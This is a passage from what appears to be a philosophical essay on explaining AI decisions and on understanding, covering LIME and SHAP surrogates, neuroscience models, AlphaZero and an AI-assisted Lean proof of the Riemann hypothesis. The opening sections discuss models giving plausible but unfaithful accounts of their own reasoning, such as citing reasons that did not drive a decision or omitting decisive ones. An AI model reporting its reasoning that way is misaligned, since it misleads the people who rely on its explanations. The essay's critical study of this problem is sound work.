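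Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe parts of their own computation, such as what an internal pattern represents or which words in a question affected the answer. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that models have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack. But the training requires correct explanations, which researchers have to obtain by experimenting on the model. Nobody has shown that this training would make a model's explanations reliable for influences that such experiments have not covered.

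### Whether a good justification is enough

Some philosophers and scientists think it is a mistake to look for internal processes that match an explanation. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that people who ask "Why did you say that?" want reasons that, if true, make the answer make sense, and rarely want a list of activations. Language models can give such reasons, and people are in the same position, since they explain what they said without access to their own neurons.

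Choi treats explaining as an extension of knowing. On this account, a system knows a subject if a fixed mechanism keeps producing new outputs as the subject grows. The measure is

log₂ N / C,

where N is the number of independent outputs and C is the length in bits of a full description of the system. A multiplication table with 100 entries takes about 700 bits, which gives about 0.01, and larger tables score even lower. The school method of multiplication takes about 800 bits and gives about 6.6n/800 for numbers with n digits, which grows without limit. If a model's justifications are as open-ended as its answers and are also correct, Choi thinks it has explained itself.

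The measure does not refer to correctness, so the standard for a correct explanation has to come from elsewhere. Choi's standard is consistency with the subject, and Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 fully meets it because that method does give 95. The same explanation fails if a correct explanation must describe what produced the answer. The dispute is over which standard to use, and the measure cannot settle it.

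The comparison with people also supports the other side. Psychologists found that shoppers were wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings. The position of the stockings was an ordinary cause, which a shopper could have named in a few words without knowing anything about neurons. "The professor preferred A" is equally ordinary, and a model could say it without tracing its activations. A model that leaves it out has given the wrong reason at the level where Choi says explanations belong.

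Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, defends a more limited position about AI systems that make moral decisions, such as a driverless bus in an emergency. Brophy accepts that the reasons a model gives may not reflect what produced its decision, and warns that assuming they do leads to misplaced trust. Brophy proposes judging the reasons publicly, by whether they are intelligible and fit accepted norms, and calls this standard "sound confabulation". It is a reasonable test of whether a decision is justified, but it cannot show why the system made the decision or what it will do next time.

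Wang's warning against mistaking a plausible reason for an explanation also applies to the reasons a model gives for its output. An explanation needs evidence connecting it to what produced the output, but getting that evidence does not require a complete description of the network. If a bank's model refuses a loan and cites low income, the bank can raise the income on the application and see whether the decision changes. If the decision stays the same, the cited reason does not explain the refusal, even if it fits the bank's policy. An explanation that passes this test may still omit other causes.

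How much it matters whether an explanation describes the system's actual reasoning depends on the question. Someone who wants to know why 36 + 59 = 95 can check the school method and loses nothing if Claude used another. A refused applicant cannot check the decision that way. If the stated reason was low income but income had no influence, the applicant may spend a year raising their income without improving their chances, and an auditor checking for discrimination will examine the wrong factor.

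When a decision follows from a separate set of rules and a language model only explains it, anyone can check the explanation against the rules, so the model's internal workings matter much less. Even then, a true reason may be of little use. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family whose application for public housing in the United States fails for two reasons: its assets exceed $100,000, and it owns a suitable home. The model Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused because of the home.

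Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models and checked whether changing only the facts each one cited could reverse the decision. For refusals with several reasons, the best models passed 92% to 99% of the time, and the worst passed 23%. Models did worse when there were four or more independent reasons. Checking whether the cited reasons were true barely helped find the explanations that failed. A strong model used as a judge could identify them, but only when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

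## Cases from science and mathematics where results came before understanding

An applicant who asks why a housing authority refused them wants an explanation of one decision. Scientists who use a model usually want to understand something outside it, such as how the brain controls an arm. If step 4 of the argument from aims is right, systems built only to predict should give them little help. Cases from neuroscience, medicine and chess now test this idea, and in a case from mathematics, people were certain of a result before anyone could fully explain it.

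### Better predictions of the brain

*Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) compares older and newer models of how brain cells respond. Some of these models run devices that use signals from the part of the brain that controls movement to steer a robotic arm or a cursor.

A method from 1986 assumed that each neuron has a preferred direction of movement, and that its firing rate depends on the angle between that direction and the intended one:

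firing rate = b + m cos(θ − θ₀)

Here θ is the intended direction, θ₀ is the neuron's preferred direction, b is its baseline rate and m is how strongly it responds. The program draws an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, with a longer arrow the faster the neuron fires. It then adds the arrows to work out the intended movement. If a neuron that prefers "down" contributes an arrow of length 10 and one that prefers "left" contributes an arrow of length 4, their sum points about 22° left of straight down.

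The method wrongly assumes that typical neurons follow the cosine rule and that their preferred directions are evenly spread. Simple linear methods like this one still worked well enough that researchers used them for nearly three decades. Later, a research group trained a neural network to predict movements from brain activity without assuming anything about what the neurons represent. The network was faster and more accurate than the best of the older methods, but its builders could not describe how a neuron's firing rate affected the predicted movement.

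Research on vision followed the same course. In early models, a cell adds up the light falling on some parts of its field of view and subtracts the light falling on others. These models predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well but failed on photographs and films. Neural networks did much better. Even one trained only on white noise, like the "snow" on an untuned television, made fairly good predictions for natural scenes.

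Chirimuuta judges the models by de Regt's criterion that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can tell roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. The early vision model meets this criterion because anyone can see that more light in the right place should make the cell fire faster. The model also suggests how neurons might be wired together and why this would be an efficient way to process images. The network can be used to predict how a cell would respond to a different image, so it goes some way towards passing Woodward's test, but it does not show why the cell computes this function rather than another.

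Chirimuuta argues that the trade-off would remain even if researchers eventually learned to interpret these networks. If they could write out the whole equation, it would have so many nonlinear terms that nobody could see at a glance what changing one of them would do, so the simple models would still be easier to understand.

That reply shows that the simple model will stay more intelligible than the network, but not that neuroscientists understand the brain less well for having both. They can use the network to find where the simple model fails, and Chirimuuta cites the neuroscientist Omri Barak's view that studying how trained networks work can suggest new hypotheses about real neurons.

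The reply also gives a reason for the trade-off that has little to do with aims. The network is hard to understand because the relationship between images and neural responses is complicated. If a neuroscientist who wanted only to understand vision somehow wrote an equally accurate model by hand, the equation would be just as hard to read.

Chirimuuta also concludes that understanding is not factive, because the models that provide more of it are false. A defender of factivity could answer, as Strevens does about ideal gases, that the early vision model is roughly true of how cells respond to dots and bars. The model would then give scientists some understanding of those responses, but much less of what happens when an animal looks at a forest.

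### Evidence that a model matches the world

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding something through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing being studied, rather than the model's opacity. Scientists often learn from models without knowing exactly how they work. If a climate model has to calculate 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, nobody needs to know whether the program starts from the 5 or the 1 to understand the climate.

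The economist Thomas Schelling modelled segregation by placing two kinds of coin on a checkerboard, leaving some squares empty. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours therefore moves if only two are of its own kind, but stays if three are. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

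This model is completely transparent, but on its own it shows only how segregation could arise. To claim that it explains segregation in real cities, researchers needed evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours drive where they move. Years later, they found limited evidence of this. If they had instead found that racist institutions caused all segregation, the model would not have explained it.

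Sullivan's medical example is Deep Patient, a neural network from 2016 that uses patients' medical records to predict future illness. It predicted a wide range of conditions, including schizophrenia and severe diabetes, more accurately than competing models, but it was more opaque. Sullivan argues that doctors could use such a model to understand disease if they had evidence that the patterns it relies on reflect what happens in patients. Suppose it predicted diabetes largely from how often a patient's blood sugar had been tested. Doctors order more tests when they already suspect diabetes, so they could get accurate predictions and learn nothing about the disease from them. The network that predicted orbits is a real example of a model that was accurate without relying on the underlying law, in this case Newton's.

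But the doctors could discover the problem with the blood tests only if they knew the model was relying on those tests. In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022), Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart argue against Sullivan that scientists' poor understanding of neural networks does limit what they can understand by using them. They accept Sullivan's claim for a weak kind of understanding but reject it for explanatory understanding. Beisbart returned to the question in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025).

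Comparing Deep Patient with Schelling's model supports Räz and Beisbart. Users of Schelling's model can ignore details such as the programming language because they don't affect the result, and everyone knows the one rule that does. In Deep Patient, whatever plays the role of that rule is hidden. Sullivan is right that transparency is not enough, because even a transparent model needs supporting evidence. But scientists have to know roughly what a model relies on before they can look for that evidence.

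### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its training rewarded winning, regardless of whether anyone could follow its moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to identify what AlphaZero had learned that people had not, and to teach this knowledge to four grandmasters.

The researchers looked for concepts in the network's activations by comparing lines of play that AlphaZero selected with worse ones it had evaluated. They kept a concept only if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games and another version of the program could learn it from examples. The grandmasters first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions and finally tried new positions. All four did better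 on the new positions than on the first ones.

The study had four players and all of them received the teaching, so it cannot separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of practice. The players may also have learned to expect unusual answers. And a player could learn to find the right move without being able to say why it is good.

The result still counts against step 4, because people seem to have learned something general from AlphaZero even though its training had no term for reasons. AlphaZero did not explain anything to them. The researchers chose the examples, and the grandmasters had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common, much as Zagzebski and Hills say all learners must.

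### A proof without an explanation

In all these cases, people were learning from systems whose outputs could be wrong, whereas a proof leaves no doubt about the result.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns prime numbers. A number near n has roughly a 1 in ln n chance of being prime. Adding up 1/ln n for every whole number from 2 to 1,000,000 gives an estimate of about 78,627 primes in that range, which is 129 more than the actual count of 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the range's upper limit, which is 1,000 in this example. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that hold if the hypothesis is true.

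Its exact statement is about the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers for which the sum itself has no finite value. The hypothesis says that wherever this function equals zero, apart from the points −2, −4, −6 and so on, s has a real part of exactly ½. Computers had located more than ten trillion zeros on this line and none off it. That was a good reason to predict that the next one would be there too, but it could not rule out an exception.

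On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. His plan was to adapt a method that proves a similar statement in a simpler setting, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Claude proposed the decisive choice in carrying out this plan, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians decide that a proof is correct. The release contained a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

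The argument had no version for people to read. Alpöge admitted not having mastered much of the mathematics around it, and thought it wrong to post an enormous unreadable document. The note gave the length of such a document as more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge later called a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as about 60,000.

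### How people checked it

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four criteria for trusting a proof in Lean. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared the day after the release, they certified that the proof met all four:

- The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. It came from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
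- The code compiles. Dozens of people had run it and obtained the same result.
- The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent programs confirmed the match.
- The proof is valid. Several independently written checkers accepted it, including two that come with a proof that they cannot accept a false one.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version proves exactly the same theorems and had passed every check by the next day.

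The first criterion is the one a computer cannot settle alone, because people have to understand what the hypothesis means before a computer can check a proof of it. Fukui recounts that the meaning of an early version of Mathlib's statement depended on a value nobody had chosen. The function ζ has no value at s = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the definitions happened to assign one. If that value had been zero, the function would have had a "zero" off the line, and the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Two mathematicians worked out that the value was about −0.98, and the current statement excludes s = 1.

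### Certainty and understanding

A checked proof shows that a theorem must be true, so it is more than a prediction. The contrast between predicting and understanding therefore leaves out certainty, which a person or a machine can provide.

A much smaller theorem shows that people can be certain a result is true without understanding why. The first n odd numbers always add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One proof starts from the fact that the rule holds for n = 1. If it holds for some n, adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so it also holds for n + 1. This leaves no doubt, but many people who follow it still wonder why the sum is a square. Another proof starts with one dot and adds three more around two of its sides to make a 2 × 2 square, then five more to make a 3 × 3 square, and so on. Each new odd number is exactly the number of dots it takes to add one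 row and one column to the square.

People were certain the Lean proof was correct without having followed its argument. Every step is public, and anyone can look up which earlier steps it depends on. Anyone with the file can also inspect a neural network's parameters, but researchers dispute what those parameters mean, whereas each line of Lean has an exact meaning. The proof was opaque only because it was too long and drew on too much mathematics for anyone to take in. This supports Chirimuuta's claim that writing out the whole equation inside a network would not make it intelligible.

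Formal checking can still help someone see what an argument depends on. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written a 60-page argument that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A referee who doubted the argument, but had not looked for a mistake in it, suggested formalizing it in Lean. To do this, Fukui had to state separately an assumption that the manuscript had passed over. The argument had treated a polynomial that is not the square of another polynomial as if its values could never be square numbers. But t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, and when t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. Lean confirmed that the theorem would follow from the missing assumption, so Fukui knew exactly what was left to prove.

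### What mathematicians have explained since

Within days, mathematicians could describe the overall route of the Riemann proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three stages, which in simplified form are:

1. Take certain weighted sums over the primes up to x and subtract their expected size. The result stays below x^(½ + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes, throughout ranges that run from some number Y to Y^(3/2), such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Such ranges occur however far one goes.
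2. If ζ had a zero with a real part greater than ½, the sums would have to break through that ceiling somewhere in those ranges. So there is no such zero.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so a zero to the left of it would have a partner to the right. There are none on the right, so they all lie on the line.

Someone who follows these stages already understands something. They can say what would happen if there were a zero off the line, which is the kind of question used in Woodward's test. But they cannot explain why the ceiling in stage 1 holds, and nearly all the difficulty is in proving that. The proof uses a chain of about √x theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. When x is a million, the chain has about 1,000 lifts.

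The first attempts at a readable proof stop at the same point. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working guide with the help of several AI systems. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses that it does not prove. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, posted on 2 December, gives a short derivation that needs the sums only at fourth powers, such as 16 and 81. It also does not derive the key arithmetic bound. Both works rely on the Lean proof for the missing steps, so the gaps can certainly be filled.

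The demand for an explanation has been strong. Three days after the certification, three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration whose goals include a proof that people can read. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk by the number theorist Jack Thorne (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, according to a digest of early reactions (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

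That may be too pessimistic, since the proof shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days. People can also come to understand a proof that an AI system found. AI had earlier proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. By October 2026, human experts had made sense of that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

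### Whether a proof has to give insight

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians should expect more from a proof than certainty. For most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true, and could share those ideas with others, who used them to prove more. A proof also let each reader believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they could check it alone. De Toffoli and Duede think a proof should be intelligible, be shareable, and give people insight, and that the recent AI proofs do not meet this standard.

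Their description of what is missing is accurate, but that does not mean the theorem is unproved. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can check the Lean proof without relying on Alpöge's word, although they must trust the checking software. Mathematicians have also long accepted results that no individual could check by reading, and Fukui gives several examples. The 1976 proof of the four colour theorem relied on computer checks that nobody could have done by hand. The original classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and no referee ever read all of it. Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible, and then said they were only "99% certain" of it.

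These examples also count against the human side of the argument from aims, because the mathematicians wanted to understand and still produced results that no one person fully understood.

De Toffoli and Duede's point is better stated as the claim that a proof can be good for one use and poor for another. The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that the real product of mathematicians' work is human understanding. By that standard, the Lean proof is unfinished, even though the theorem is certain. Fukui calls the gap an "understanding debt" and says that someone has to supply the missing understanding, because only minds that understand a method can apply it to new problems.

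That last claim is doubtful. Claude helped transfer a method from one setting to another before any person understood the whole result, and an AI system might reuse the chain of theta lifts in the same way. If so, mathematics could keep producing theorems without people understanding the methods. People would then want explanations because they value understanding for its own sake, or because they need it to decide which questions are worth asking.

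### Credit for explaining

Yates suggests that producing mathematics may no longer be the bottleneck if AI systems can generate proofs in large numbers. The mathematician Terence Tao has called on mathematicians to value the work of digesting proofs. Fukui points out that this work currently earns little credit, since a guide to someone else's proof is not a new theorem.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use AI but now requires each submission to come with a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

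The rule treats explaining as evidence of understanding, but a video is fairly weak evidence. An author could recite a script written by an AI system, like the pupil who recited the proof about primes. Questions from an audience would be harder to prepare for.

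## Whether AI decisions can be explained to the people concerned

An audience can question an author about a proof, but someone refused a loan has to ask the bank about its model. According to Step 5 of the argument from aims, such a decision either can't be explained or can be explained only by adding something to the model. But some models are simple enough that their decisions can be explained without any addition.

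### A refusal worked out by hand

Suppose that a bank has trained this model on past applications:

log-odds of approval = 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.8 × late payments − 1

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are zero when p is 50%, and the bank approves every application with a higher probability. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and two late payments has log-odds of 1.5 − 1.6 − 1 = −1.1, or a probability of 25%, so the bank refuses the application.

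| Income | Late payments | Log-odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 2 | −1.1 | 25% | Refuse |
| 30,000 | 1 | −0.3 | 43% | Refuse |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% | Approve |
| 60,000 | 2 | 0.4 | 60% | Approve |

A refused applicant who asks for an explanation might be asking any of three questions, and the calculation fully answers the question of why the model gave this output. It also passes Woodward's test, since anyone with the formula can work out how different inputs would have changed the output. The applicant would have got the loan with no late payments, or with an income above 52,000. The model was trained only to reduce its prediction errors, yet nobody had to add anything to it to find this out, so it is a counterexample to step 4 as well.

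The formula does not show why borrowers in this position default. People pay late because they are ill, have lost a job or forget, and the model treats all these cases alike. The formula also does not show why the bank is right to refuse. The bank might be wrong to count a payment that arrived one day late, or to set the cutoff at 50%. But the applicant needs to know how the formula led to the refusal to raise these objections, or to notice that the bank has recorded a late payment that never happened.

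Even this model could be opaque in practice. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes three sources of opacity. Developers may keep a model secret, the people affected may lack the technical knowledge to follow it, or the model may be too complex for anyone to follow. The bank could remove the first two by publishing the formula and having someone explain it in ordinary language, so only the third gives any support to step 5.

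The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models often predict about as well as neural networks, and that developers should use the simple models when they do. Fleisher agrees that developers should use simple models in such cases, but notes that many see an advantage in neural networks for tasks such as translation and image recognition.

### Approximating an opaque model

When a network is too complex to follow, developers often explain its outputs with a second, simpler model, called a surrogate. Fleisher describes how LIME would do this for a refused loan:

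1. The program makes many altered copies of the application, with different incomes or debts, for instance.
2. It runs the original model on each copy.
3. It fits a linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real application.
4. It reports which inputs matter most in that formula.

In the third step, the program looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ wᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²,

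where f is the original model, xᵢ is an altered copy and wᵢ is larger the closer the copy is to the real application.

SHAP uses Shapley values to split the difference between one applicant's log-odds and the average into a contribution from each input. Suppose the bank's average applicant earns 40,000 and has one late payment, which gives log-odds of 0.2. The refused applicant's log-odds are 1.3 lower. In the interventional version of SHAP, income contributes 0.05 × (30 − 40) = −0.5 to this difference and late payments contribute −0.8 × (2 − 1) = −0.8.

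These methods can reveal serious faults. Fleisher recounts how LIME showed that a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the background. Most of the wolves in its training data had been photographed in snow, so the program would have failed on other pictures.

But a surrogate that is accurate for one case can be wrong about another. Suppose an opaque model follows the loan formula for incomes below 60,000 but ignores late payments for higher incomes. If LIME tried only small changes to the first applicant's income, it would recover the formula exactly. For an applicant with an income of 70,000 and four late payments, that formula would give a probability of 33%, while the model would give 92%.

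People can also misread an accurate explanation. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that participants understood lists of important inputs better than other kinds of explanation, but that easily understood explanations were also likely to mislead them, even when true. An applicant who hears that late payments mattered most might conclude that nobody with two late payments can get a loan, even though the bank would approve someone with two late payments and an income of 60,000.

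Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) add in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that surrogates often use concepts supplied by the explainer, which users may mistake for the model's own. For example, LIME divides a photograph into regions before greying out the unimportant ones, but the network may not divide the photograph that way.

### Whether an explanation of a network can be true

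Some philosophers think that better methods would not remove the difficulty. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, starts from the view that scientific explanations must be true, so explaining an output requires access to the process that produced it. He argues that no one has this access to deep networks, because even someone who examined all the weights and training data could not trace a particular decision to its causes. He concludes that researchers should instead aim to help people understand networks, since false but useful models can provide understanding.

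Páez also has practical reasons for this change of aim. A physics student can hope to master the best explanations in physics, but a doctor or parole officer who uses a network will not become a computer scientist. The help they need to understand it depends on what they already know and what they need to do. Trust also depends on more than explanation, since two people with the same information may disagree about whether to act on a model's output because one has more to lose.

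Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that networks are already explainable by the usual philosophical accounts of explanation. On Hempel's account, for example, one would deduce the output from the network's weights, the input values and the rule that the network picks the most probable category. They argue that other accounts, which explain events by probabilities, causal processes or mechanisms, also apply. In their view, a longer explanation may be harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into one that people can understand more easily.

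An explanation that meets Erasmus and colleagues' standard might be of little help to the person concerned. Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* describes a small network that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. It has 80 inputs and three hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 units. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has more than 1,360 weights. A prisoner who received all the weights, the input values and the rules for combining them would, by that standard, have an explanation of the score.

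In the later *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that their claim is trivial if "explanation" means whatever caused the output, known or unknown, and false if it means a true account that someone can give. It is false in the second sense for two reasons. First, many different networks could fit the same data equally well, so nobody can verify which one produced the output. Second, Hempel's account requires general laws, and a list of weights describes only one particular object.

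The first reason is weak. The data may not determine which network training produces, but the bank knows which one it is using, because it has a file with every weight. Randomness in training doesn't prevent the bank from repeating the calculation afterwards. Researchers can also test claims about what happens between input and output, as they did with Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of preeclampsia.

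The second reason is better, but it counts only against Hempel's account. People can explain how a particular clock works by describing its parts and what they do, without any law about that clock. A network also has parts and activities, so true explanations of its outputs are possible, though the complete ones may be useless to almost everyone. Páez largely agrees with Erasmus and colleagues that people lack an account they can understand.

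### Approximation or rationalisation

Surrogates are meant to fill this gap, but critics call them rationalisations. Fleisher sets out the objection like this:

1. A surrogate works differently from the original model.
2. It does not always give the same outputs.
3. An account with both these faults probably provides no significant understanding of the original.
4. So surrogates provide no significant understanding of the models they are supposed to explain.

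Fleisher accepts the first two premises. As Rudin points out, a surrogate that always matched the original would make the original unnecessary. Fleisher rejects the third because many good scientific models have the same faults. Vampire bats feed other bats that have failed to find blood. Biologists use a model to explain how this habit could have evolved. In the model, bats interact only in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population. None of this is true of real bats, but the model shows how sharing can benefit the bats that share. Fleisher argues that LIME likewise makes a network simple enough to follow, marks unimportant inputs by setting their influence to zero, and directs attention to the pattern that matters.

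This is a good reply to the general objection, since falsehood alone does not make a surrogate useless. But the reply does not show that any particular surrogate is good. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, but an applicant who receives a chart of important inputs may have no idea how far it applies. Fleisher acknowledges that a model can be simple just because it is wrong, and counts simplicity in a surrogate's favour only if the surrogate also succeeds in other ways.

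Strevens's view of idealisation suggests a stricter test, which is whether the factors a surrogate sets to zero really make no difference. If a chart gives an applicant's postcode no weight, the bank can check this by changing the postcode and seeing whether the decision changes. A surrogate that passed such tests for one applicant would still need testing for the next.

In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) also argue that the results of these methods should be testable, as scientific explanations are. They describe how particle physicists tested what a network had learned. Adding certain physical quantities to the training data hardly improved the network's performance, but removing the information about them ruined it. The network had evidently been using that information, although the test did not show how. Similarly, for many purposes, a refused applicant needs to know only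 which information the model used.

Fleisher is stricter about justifications, holding that a bank that cites low income has not given the explanation it owes unless the decision was actually based on income.

### Explaining by goals and reasons

Zerilli argues that people often don't need to know how a network computes its output to judge whether a decision is justified. When a city council bans tall buildings, people can judge the decision without scans of the councillors' brains, as long as they know that the council wanted to protect the area's parks and believed the ban would do so.

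Zerilli extends this to machines by drawing on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, one can predict a chess computer's moves fairly well by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli claims that an account in these terms can be good enough if it is brief and people can use it to predict what the system will do. He does not claim that machines literally have beliefs.

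A parole network's "beliefs" would include generalisations from its training data. In one example Zerilli imagines, the network treats offenders over 21 as high-risk if their offence rates above 8 for seriousness. It also treats people with many previous offences as high-risk, and those who have behaved well as low-risk. Someone who knows these rules can predict that the network will classify a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence rated 7 as low-risk. If the rules instead linked Hispanic heritage to high risk, that would be enough for a prisoner to challenge the decision.

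Zerilli also argues for this standard because it treats humans and machines alike. People accept explanations in terms of goals and reasons from human officials, whose brains are no easier to follow than neural networks, so they should normally accept such explanations for machines that do the same job. But human explanations set a low standard, as shown by the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings. Banks can also rerun a model's decision with one fact changed far more easily than a loan officer's, so it's reasonable to expect them to check whether that fact made a difference.

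Predicting ordinary cases isn't enough to show that an explanation is right. Having a safety deposit box, for example, predicted which applicants would get a loan but didn't influence the lender. Zerilli cites a risk assessment tool that used 137 variables, though researchers could predict its results from only an offender's age and number of previous convictions. The tool may have relied mainly on those two, or on other things that usually go with them. To find out which, someone would have to change age or convictions while keeping everything else the same. Zerilli's own requirement that the factors cited must actually have influenced the decision seems to call for such a test.

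Zerilli acknowledges that the main difficulty is finding the generalisations a network has learned. Goals and reasons are a good way to present an explanation, but researchers still need LIME, experiments on the network or some other method to find its content. Zerilli's argument is about systems too simple to conceal the real basis for their decisions, so language models that give reasons for their own outputs need separate testing.

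### What the explanation is for

How good an explanation has to be also depends on why people want it. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning’s Black Box Explanation Problems*, distinguishes the proximate aim of explaining a model, which is to help someone understand some aspect of it, from the ultimate aim. In science, the ultimate aim is to understand the world, but elsewhere it may have nothing to do with understanding.

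In one of Boge's examples, people at a conference had to choose between a human surgeon, with a 15% risk of death, and a robot with a 2% risk, whose workings nobody could explain. All but one chose the human. If an explanation persuaded patients to accept the safer operation, its ultimate purpose would be to save lives. In another example, hiring software ranks a Black woman last, partly because of her race and sex. If an explanation revealed this to the staff, they could be held responsible if they still rejected her.

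Boge's distinction helps explain why researchers disagree about whether explanations work, since they may be judging them by different aims. But an ultimate aim can be a poor guide to whether an explanation is good. A false story about the robot might persuade as many patients as a true one, and it would be just as persuasive if the robot were the more dangerous choice. In the hiring case, by contrast, a false explanation would fail to achieve its aim, because the staff would not learn what they were responsible for.

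Boge and Mosig's history of scurvy also shows why a reliable method may not be enough. The British navy gave sailors lemons every day from 1797 because lemons had worked in a trial. The remedy then failed unpredictably for more than a century, because boiling the juice or storing it in copper weakened it. Only the discovery of vitamin C explained the failures. Doctors who know that a robot has been safe, but not why, may likewise not notice when a change in conditions makes it dangerous.

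### Rules that people can learn from machines

All these proposals assume that people will understand more when they receive an explanation. Researchers have tested this assumption using Michie's ultra-strong standard, which requires a system to teach people to perform better. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton et al. (2018) used a type of program that learns logical rules from examples. Participants could not learn a concept about relationships from the examples alone, but they could correctly apply the definition the program had learned.

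Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that such rules can also make people perform worse. Their program learned to win at noughts and crosses, and they turned its rules into words and pictures. Three trials with the ordinary game showed no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already played well. The researchers then disguised the game as a contest for nine territories on three islands. A player won by taking all three territories on one island or three with the same resource. These sets of three match the winning lines in noughts and crosses.

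In the main experiment, people recruited online chose a move in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then were tested on rotated or reflected versions of the first 15. During training, everyone learned which of two moves was right, and some also received an explanation based on the program's rules. The researchers analysed 58 people with middling scores on the first test, 29 who received explanations and 29 who did not.

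The effect of explanations depended on how far ahead the player had to think. For wins in two moves, the rule was to leave yourself with two pairs and your opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's pieces in a winning line whose third place is free, and the opponent can block only one pair at a time. People who received this explanation did better than those who had studied alone (p = 0.028, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur less than 3% of the time if explanations had no effect). For wins in three moves, the rule had seven parts, and the people who received it did worse than before (p = 0.005). Explanations did not clearly help with wins in one move, where applying the rule took as much effort as looking for the winning move.

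Ai and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps only if people can learn it and if using it is easier than solving the problem without it. Their evidence comes from one game and a small group of people chosen for their middling scores, and the results from an even smaller group of students were unclear. Still, the study is a useful warning that a correct explanation can be worse than none. The bank's formula would probably meet both conditions because it has only two inputs, while the parole network's list of 1,360 weights certainly would not.

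### Telling when a model is wrong

Someone may understand how a model works without knowing whether it is right. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish three things a person might learn from an explanation: what the model will predict, what the correct answer is, and whether the model has made a mistake. They assume that the explanation comes entirely from the model and that the model has already made the best prediction it can.

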